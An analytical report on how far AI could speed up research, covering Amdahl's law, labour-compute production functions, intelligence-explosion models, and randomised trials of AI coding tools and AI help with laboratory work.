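Facilities can reduce this problem by screening requests before they enter the queue. If a cheap preliminary test removes half of the 16 monthly requests, the facility again receives eight. Any gain then comes from these being better experiments than the original eight. Wang warns that such a filter must not quietly replace a mandatory final check.

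### Removing one bottleneck after another

Once a group has sped up one step, it has a reason to work on the next. Lambert (2026) describes such a shift in AI research in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He writes that the best researchers today are known for implementing their ideas in complex computing systems. He expects AI to speed up that engineering enormously over the next few years, so good ideas can become much more valuable than good execution.

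The essay *On the Brutality of Amdahl's Law* (November 2026) argues that removing bottlenecks one after another produces steady rather than explosive overall growth. Whether this is right depends on what remains after each removal. For example, a research group might eliminate one slow step a year from a 100-week project. The project could have ten steps of ten weeks each, or each step the group eliminates could make up a tenth of the time then remaining.

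| Years | Ten equal steps: weeks left | Speedup | A tenth of the remainder each year: weeks left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 70 | 1.43 | 72.9 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.50 | 53.1 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 10 | 10.00 | 38.7 | 2.58 |

If a project has ten equal steps, each removal speeds up the project more than the one before, and the tenth leaves nothing to do. If each removal instead cuts only a tenth of the remaining time, the project speeds up by a steady 11% a year. The second pattern is plausible for a process with many small steps. A one-week approval is easy to overlook in a 100-week project, but it takes up a tenth of the time once the project is down to ten weeks.

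Steady growth also requires each removal to take as long as the last. If removing a bottleneck is research, and that research speeds up along with everything else, the second removal takes 0.9 years, the third 0.81 years, and so on. These intervals never add up to more than ten years, however many removals there are, so research would speed up without limit within a decade. Writing a better simulator might speed up in this way, but building a laboratory or changing a law probably would not. Groups also tend to remove the easiest bottlenecks first, which would make later intervals longer. The essay's conclusion is therefore a reasonable expectation for research that depends on buildings and institutions, but it doesn't follow from Amdahl's law alone.

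### Steps that more workers cannot shorten

These replies don't settle how much an enormous number of AI researchers could achieve by working in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models get this wrong. These models include diminishing returns to extra researchers, but still allow technology to advance arbitrarily fast if enough people work on it at once.

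Trammell gives the example of doubling productivity at a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers couldn't do it in ten minutes, no matter how many joined the team. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Suppose one team needs six four-week rounds, or 24 weeks. Ten teams could test ten changes in each round and perhaps finish in four rounds, but even a million teams would need at least one round. An accurate simulator of the production line could shorten the rounds or let the teams test many changes in parallel.

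Trammell calls such aids "parallelization technology", meaning whatever helps people or AI systems divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. In the model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelisation technology can absorb. Suppose the available effort doubles every year, while the usable maximum starts at four times today's effort and grows by 50% a year. The limit has no effect for almost five years. After that, useful effort grows by 50% a year instead of doubling, and by year ten less than a quarter of the available effort is useful.

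This matters most for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating rate. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, Trammell's model gives the same results as the standard ones. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

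Amdahl's Law applies to AI research too, even though a company with enough chips could run many experiments at once. A training run contains calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips don't shorten that sequence. Trying every combination of parameter values is also impossible. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion combinations.

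A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell expects them to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. That could bring a large one-off gain. But identical copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Naam also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026).

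Trammell's argument extends Amdahl's to a world in which AI does every research task, leaving no slow human share. The strength of the effect is unknown. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them, and that hardly anyone has studied how quickly the limit rises. One proposed experiment would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. The limit applies only to the number of researchers, so AI systems that chose experiments better could still need fewer rounds.

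### Finding ways around the limits

Amodei's forecast for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) already allows for slow steps. He notes that the response time of the physical world may limit even very capable AI systems. He therefore asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024).

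*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on the essay, lists Amodei's five limiting factors. Experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody can produce instantly, and some systems are intrinsically complex. People may resist change or may need to stay involved, and physical laws set hard limits.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. His essay's main reason for optimism about biology, quoted in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, is that the field's biggest advances come from broad tools for measuring living systems or intervening in them precisely. He writes that such tools "cut through intrinsic complexity and data limitations".

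The benefit of replacing a slow step depends heavily on the period considered. Suppose an AI system spends a year developing a two-week test on cells to replace a ten-week experiment on mice. A laboratory that runs these experiments one after another saves eight weeks each time, so it recovers the year only with its seventh experiment. If a hundred laboratories use the test, together they recover the year with their first experiments. But someone first has to run mouse experiments to show that the cell test predicts their results. The slow step therefore limits research much more in the first few years than in the following decades.

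Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that shortages of AI training data would slow an intelligence explosion but are unlikely to stop it from accelerating. It responds to the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect.

Some participants in the discussion of Amodei's essay think it overstates the limits. One says AI could put more intellectual work into these bottlenecks than civilisation has ever spent on any topic, and doubts that anyone can be confident most of them can't be sped up or avoided. That is a good reason not to treat today's slow steps as permanent, but it doesn't show that AI will find alternatives within ten years. Another participant expects human-like robots to make real-world experiments at least ten times faster than working through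 people. They could do that only where hands-on work takes up most of the time. If hands-on work takes 4 of the 22 weeks of experiments and the rest is spent waiting for cells to grow, robots that work ten times faster than people save 3.6 weeks.

An Anthropic employee in the same discussion reads Amodei's timetable partly as a prediction about how much change people will want. On that reading, some steps could stay slow even after AI finds a faster way to do them.

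## Researchers and computing power in models of AI research

AI experiments run on computers and don't require breeding mice or recruiting patients, but they are still a slow step in the research. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher usually has to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. Each run takes time and occupies chips that other experiments could use.

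Most of the computing power goes to this kind of testing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, which produce the models it releases. The other 90% was experiment compute, used to test ideas.

A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and each new model may take months to train. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats these as the two main obstacles to very fast progress once AI does all AI research. Suppose each generation of a model takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI did the research instantly, a generation would take three months instead of twelve, a fourfold speedup. Going faster would require shorter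 training runs, which Forethought thinks are plausible because better methods roughly halve the compute needed for a given result every six months. A company could use that gain to finish the same run sooner instead of training a larger model.

### Whether some human task would hold AI back

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman's critique of the AI 2027 forecast, focuses less on compute than on the other work of building a model, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. Newman expected some of these activities to resist automation, and the forecast makes little allowance for this. *AI 2027* estimated how long each step would take people with no AI help and no extra compute, then divided by the expected speedup from AI. It put the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to an AI far better than people at everything, at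 95 years of human work, which would take about four and a half months at 250 times the human rate.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that no activity would lag behind at the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, because the milestone covers all the work of building better models. As an analogy, he said he would expect pure mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster if someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, since the copies could do whatever the originals could.

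He applied the same reasoning to Newman's calculation that ten activities making up 1% of the work would limit the speedup to a factor of 100. An AI that was no better than people at those ten activities, but 30 times faster, would raise the limit to 3,000.

Newman answered that speed doesn't help with a task that an AI does badly. Many fast AI systems that choose poor experiments might still need people to choose for them. Greenblatt responded that such systems wouldn't have reached the milestone yet. Newman conceded the point in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, but added that milestones defined this broadly might take longer to reach. The argument about lagging activities therefore still applies to the period before full automation, which AI companies are in now.

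Greenblatt thought any limit after that point would have to come from compute. He guessed that much better judgement and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He estimated that the best employee of an AI company uses compute perhaps ten times as effectively as the median one. An AI ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would use compute 100 times as effectively as that employee. The tenfold gap is a guess, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues beyond the human range. Greenblatt himself thought the forecast's speedups were too high, and Newman still doubted they were possible with roughly fixed supplies of compute and real-world data.

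### The same company in two formulas

Economists usually describe this problem with two inputs. Let L be research labour and K experiment compute, both set to 1 at today's levels, and let α be the weight on compute. One standard production function, called Cobb-Douglas, is

research output = K^α × L^(1−α)

The other allows for stronger bottlenecks:

research output = (α × K^θ + (1 − α) × L^θ)^(1/θ)

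Here θ is the bottleneck parameter from Jones's model, applied to two inputs instead of many tasks. As θ approaches zero, the second formula turns into the first.

Suppose a company replaces each researcher with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour with the same compute. With equal weights on labour and compute, Cobb-Douglas gives a speedup of the square root of 900, or 30. With θ = −1, the second formula gives 1/(0.5 + 0.5/900), or just under 2. Amdahl's formula gives the same result for a project in which half of the work goes 900 times faster.

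Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate how fast progress could be with unlimited labour. The table adds the 900-fold case.

| θ | Speedup with 900 times the labour | Speedup with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 30 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
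| −1 | Just under 2 | 2 |

With 900 times the labour, research output differs by a factor of three between θ = 0 and θ = −0.2. As labour grows without limit, output has no ceiling at θ = 0, but at θ = −0.2 it cannot exceed 32 times its initial level.

Equal weights are a convenient assumption. If companies buy the most cost-effective mix of inputs, their spending shares give the right weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute made up the rest, 900 times the labour would speed up research 9.7 times under Cobb-Douglas and 1.5 times with θ = −1. However, no company can currently hire a researcher who thinks 30 times faster, so its budget may not show how much such a researcher would be worth.

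### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews about this 900-fold case with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In the scenario, compute kept growing at its recent rate, with enough extra to run the AI copies. The researchers first considered how much faster a past project of their own, one that had lasted at least a month, would have gone. They then estimated how quickly the field would make three, ten and thirty years' worth of ordinary progress.

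They gave answers ranging from 2 to 20 times faster and stressed how uncertain they were. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more labour wouldn't produce an enormous speedup.

The researchers disagreed about how far labour could reduce the need for compute. One thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get at it. Another thought that some experiments were far more valuable than others, so better selection could pick out many more of the valuable ones. One researcher expected a significant gain from eliminating bugs, defined broadly to include experiments that answer a misguided question. Ordinary coding errors waste little time in large runs because teams usually find them in smaller runs first.

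With equal weights, a speedup of 2 corresponds to a θ of about −1, and a speedup of 20 to about −0.07, so the interviews rule out almost none of the range. The interviewees were also a small sample from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks this sample best represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

Epoch AI had covered an earlier stage in interviews it published in August 2024. David Owen asked researchers which tasks make up AI research, how well AI did them and when it might take them over. Newman thought the resulting account focused on the experimental cycle and left out work such as creating datasets and training environments. Both sets of interviews predate the coding agents that AI companies now use, so they mainly record what researchers expected at the time.

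### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship between researchers and computing power from what companies bought. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method uses the large fall in the price of computing relative to researchers' wages over this period. If labour and compute are substitutes, a company responds by buying so much more compute that compute's share of the budget rises. If they are complements, extra compute is of little use without more researchers, so labour's share rises instead. The method estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.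 Since θ = 1 − 1/σ, a σ above 1 indicates substitutes and a σ below 1 indicates complements.

Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis in two ways. The first counted raw compute. The second counted how many "near-frontier" experiments, those near the size of the company's largest training runs, the company could run with its research compute.

| What counts as the second input | Estimated σ | Standard error allowing for poor data | What it implies |
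|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 0.66 | Easy substitution |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.42 | Almost perfect complements |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With equal weights, 900 times the labour speeds up research about 300 times if σ is 2.58, but not at all if σ is zero and the number of near-frontier experiments stays fixed.

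The results conflict because chips became cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute over the same period. That suggests compute can replace other inputs if its price is measured per chip, which fell, but that other inputs cannot replace compute if its price is measured per near-frontier experiment, which rose.

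Whitfill and Wu note that the version using raw compute has better data. In favor of the other version, they note that adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The second version has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears in both the quantity they are explaining and the factors meant to explain it, so the close statistical fit isn't reassuring. Their ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development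 compute went on experiments, although the two sources may define research compute differently.

Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A company could randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, then compare their progress. Using AI labour instead of people would make this cheaper. An even cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

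### Small experiments and large ones

Much of this disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. A company with limited compute but abundant labour could run thousands of small tests. The interviewees said that small experiments are limited more by coding time than by compute, so AI would speed them up most. But some methods work only at scale. One researcher suggested that training with human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, running more tests on the older models would not have revealed its value.

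Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the frontier and 1.5 at small scale. This suggests that researchers may need large training runs to find or use some of the best ideas.

Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is good evidence against perfect complements, but it is less informative about how weak the bottleneck is, since total compute and the number of researchers both grew rapidly over the same years.

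Estimates from other industries put θ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would limit AI research to between 2 and 100 times its present pace. Forethought's note gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, so applying them to a 900-fold change is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of more workers, not better or faster ones. In a survey that the note cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

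The note puts θ between −0.2 and 0, partly because its author finds a maximum speedup below 10 implausible. This reason is weak evidence, because it uses an intuition about the maximum speedup to choose θ, which is supposed to determine that maximum. A sceptic who finds a maximum of 5 plausible can use the same reasoning to choose a θ of −0.4.

### The slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) presents a thought experiment about a company with less labour. It compares three companies that use the same total compute, measured in years of running time on one H100, a widely used AI chip.

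| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies today | Similar to the world's 100 best |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should bring at least a tenfold speedup, and the post's best guess is 20-fold.

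The two production functions can test this inference. The post assumes that extra people working in parallel add less and less, so the fivefold difference in staff between SlowCorp and NormalCorp counts as 3.1 and the fiftyfold difference between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp as 3.2. Multiplying each by the fiftyfold difference in time gives SlowCorp 154 times less effective labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp 162 times more. With equal weights and no allowance for ability, the results are:

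| θ | SlowCorp compared with NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp compared with NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 times slower | 13 times faster |
| −0.2 | 23 times slower | 6.8 times faster |
| −1 | 78 times slower | 2 times faster |

The symmetry holds only under Cobb-Douglas. With a stronger bottleneck, SlowCorp does worse and AutomatedCorp gains less. So someone can be sure that SlowCorp would do terribly and still expect full automation to bring only a twofold speedup.

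The post anticipates this objection with a comparison to farming, where a hundredfold cut in water ruins a wheat crop but a hundredfold increase hardly helps. It replies that today's balance between labour and compute is unlikely to be special in this way, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. However, the equal weights in the calculations assume that labour and compute matter equally at today's levels. If labour is much scarcer than compute now, and compute's weight is only 10%, the ceiling for θ = −1 is 10 instead of 2.

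One commenter objected that what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, which didn't grow with total compute. Another pointed out that the field had years to adapt to more compute, whereas SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips per researcher and methods designed for a different ratio. Some of its failure would come from the sudden change rather than the shortage of labour. A SlowCorp that had always worked this way would have automated more of its testing and might do much better. That weakens the case for a large speedup at AutomatedCorp, because the case depends on how badly SlowCorp does.

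### Whether a speedup feeds on itself

Even if AI researchers made progress ten times faster at first, they could slow down as they used up the easier improvements. If progress instead kept accelerating, the result would be an intelligence explosion, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion if it needs no additional hardware.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

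constant × A^φ × (research output)^λ

Research output here combines labour and compute as in the earlier formulas. If φ is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort among researchers working in parallel. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, doubling A also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

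| Relationship between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Substitutes | φ + λ > 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| Complements | φ > 1 |

Suppose φ is 0.4 and λ is 1, so that each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If labour can easily replace compute, twice the labour eventually produces twice the research output. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about three-quarters as long as the last, and progress accelerates. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, twice the labour multiplies output by only 1.41. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 7% longer than the last, so progress gradually slows despite the large initial jump. If labour and compute are complements, fixed compute caps research output and progress slows sooner. An explosion would then require φ to exceed 1, in which case a constant number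 of human researchers could cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Forethought objects that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency also doubles the number of experiments a company can run, both inputs double and so does research output, whatever θ is. In the example, each doubling would again take three-quarters as long as the last. This holds for experiments on models of a fixed ability. But if the company puts its efficiency gains into more capable models, it can't run more near-frontier experiments, because those experiments become more demanding as fast as efficiency improves. A company could avoid this by holding its target fixed for a while and accepting a less capable model.

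The note gives a 10–40% chance of effective training compute rising 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the initial speedup, the returns to further research and the distance to physical limits as separate quantities. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in one year at about 60%. A more recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves out experiment compute, so its conditions for an explosion don't show whether a shortage of compute would prevent one.

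Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by one point. They estimate that gaining a point takes roughly 15% more effective compute, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Even using Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider too high, productivity has risen by about 9% per point since early 2025. They expect this figure to rise and don't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

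Crossing it might produce only what they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for that process to almost nothing, the other still needs the same amount, so overall efficiency can't more than double. Acceleration would then stall until AI could improve the other process as well.

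## Controlled experiments on faster coding and laboratory work

Economists can use models to estimate how much a task speedup would raise research output, but experiments have to test those estimates. Randomised trials assign AI access by chance, either to people or to tasks, so a difference in results reflects the tool rather than the kind of people who choose to use it. Much of the evidence from these trials concerns programming, which is also a large part of computational research.

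### Short exercises and real projects

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The programmers had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as quickly as possible. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that Copilot cut the time by 56%, a task speedup of about 2.3, and cites a 2024 trial at a company that found a 21% saving. Both trials used artificial tasks. Writing a basic server requires no knowledge of an existing project, the task is finished when the code passes automatic tests, and the AI model's training data probably included many similar programs.

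Becker and colleagues at METR tested real work instead. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025.

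The 246 tasks took two hours each on average. The developers reported all the time they spent, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested, so the trial measured the work needed for a finished contribution. It did not count the reviewers' time or the days a change spent waiting.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a task speedup of 0.84 in this report's terms.

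Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible on the screen. Checking and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

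Amdahl's formula has no term for work that a tool creates. Suppose a two-hour task includes 70 minutes of coding and searching. AI cuts those 70 minutes to 50 but adds 40 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. The task now takes 140 minutes instead of 120, even though the coding and searching went 1.4 times faster.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better. These comparisons are only suggestive because the trial had just 16 developers, but they fit the contrast with the 2023 HTTP server trial. Differences between the AI models can't explain that contrast, because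 the 2025 trial used much newer models and found a worse result.

In preliminary tests at METR, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a requested code change. They typically left out documentation, important tests or the project's required formatting, so a developer still had work to do before the project could accept the change.

### Felt speed and measured speed

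Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. At that rate, a task that would take two hours without AI would take 96 minutes with it, but the actual time was about 143 minutes. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, at about 0.6 both with and without AI, but they misjudged the difference AI made. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might make the same hours feel shorter, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the developers were trading speed for ease.

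This gap of about 40 percentage points is a good reason to distrust self-reported speedups, but it can't be used to correct the results of other surveys. METR knows of no other study that compared felt and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. Surveys tend to find larger gains than experiments, but some of the difference may come from better tools, since most of the surveys are from 2025 or later and most of the experiments are from 2024 or earlier. METR's staff, who know the 2025 result well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey. Their estimates may be more accurate, or they may be giving too much weight to a single trial.

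### When developers decline to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal. The table compares the estimates with those from the earlier trials.

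| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP server, 2023 | −56% | | 2.27 |
| Company trial, 2024 | −21% | | 1.27 |
| Developers' own projects, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Own projects from August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Own projects from August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

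Both newer intervals include zero. But METR (2026) thinks that the developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the raw estimates are too low.

The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so refusing meant giving up less money. Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

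Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the ten small tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. All eleven tasks would take 40 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 50%, so the trial would miss most of the benefit even if it randomised the submitted tasks perfectly. But the developer might never have attempted the 20-hour task without AI, in which case AI did not save 18 hours.

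Coding agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work was not always the same.

The second experiment's estimates are therefore weak evidence about the size of the gain, but they make the 2025 slowdown a poor guide to current tools. The returning developers are the closest comparison, and their estimate moved from a slowdown towards a speedup, but there were only ten of them.

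### From more code to more finished software

Even an accurate estimate of how much faster a task gets done doesn't show how much more software gets finished. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of code, project tasks and meetings to follow about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. Because adoption wasn't randomised, the comparison depends on the assumption that the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because the delays caused by security checks and legal approval vary widely between firms.

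After firms adopted coding agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The estimated increase in project tasks completed and put into use was statistically insignificant, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Chen and Stratton found no evidence that firms were completing fewer but larger tasks.

The delay arose in code review. Reviews took longer, more of the submitted changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Suppose a piece of software takes 50 hours of coding, 20 of review and 30 of other work. Coding 1.3 times faster reduces the total from 100 hours to 88, a speedup of 1.13. If review then takes 50% longer, the total is 98 hours and the speedup is only 1.02. Amdahl's formula gives the first figure because it assumes that the time spent on review and other work doesn't change.

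Demirer, Musolff and Yang found larger gains with a similar pattern. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started or worked on only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. More apps reached the popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The researchers attribute the smaller gains in output to the later steps, which people still lead, and expect AI to help with those too as it improves.

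Amdahl's formula can reproduce the fall from 180% to 30%. If coding took up about 36% of the original work time, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would make releases 1.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would make releases at most 1.56 times as fast. This is only a consistency check, because the 36% was derived from the formula rather than observed, and counts of code and releases don't measure time.

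### A trial with research papers as the outcome

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that followed researchers through their own projects. The company gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code, its coding agent, and surveyed them and a control group for six months. None of them had regularly used such tools before. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but didn't submit or post significantly more papers.

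*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) estimates a 3.5% increase in papers, with a confidence interval from −6.4% to +14.5%. An AI grader rated the two groups' papers about equally good. The interval includes a 14% rise in papers, which would match the rise in projects, so the result is consistent with either a bottleneck after the coding stage or no bottleneck. Six months is a short time in academic publishing, and many of the extra projects could still become papers.

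The 560 people in the control group could use whatever tools they liked, so the trial also didn't compare AI with no AI. In the group with free access, 34% used AI to clean data and 42% used it for analysis, compared with 25% and 35% of the control group. The 14% is the effect of offering someone a free subscription for two months, and regular use of an agent might have a larger effect. But the estimate could also be too high, because the participants reported their own output and Anthropic was testing a product it sells.

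Anthropic separately followed about 250 researchers who already used coding agents. Faisal reports that they started 24% more projects than the others and posted 27% more papers. These differences may arise because productive researchers adopt new tools early. Without the randomised part of the study, the differences could be mistaken for a large effect of AI.

### Single steps and whole procedures in the laboratory

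Laboratory work involves manual skill and waiting, as well as steps that software can help with. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) spent eight weeks testing 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, three of which made up the core of a longer procedure.

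Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed that core procedure, a difference well within chance. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest case was growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked across the tasks, more people completed the stage with AI than without.

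A gain on one step can be hard to detect in the results for a whole procedure. Suppose success at each step is independent, and AI raises success at growing cells from 55% to 69% but changes nothing else. The share of people completing the procedure would rise from 6.6% to 8.2%, about one extra person in a group of 77. A trial of this size could not detect that difference. In a later analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large benefit, but it doesn't show whether the benefit was modest or absent. Trained scientists may also be held back by quite different steps.

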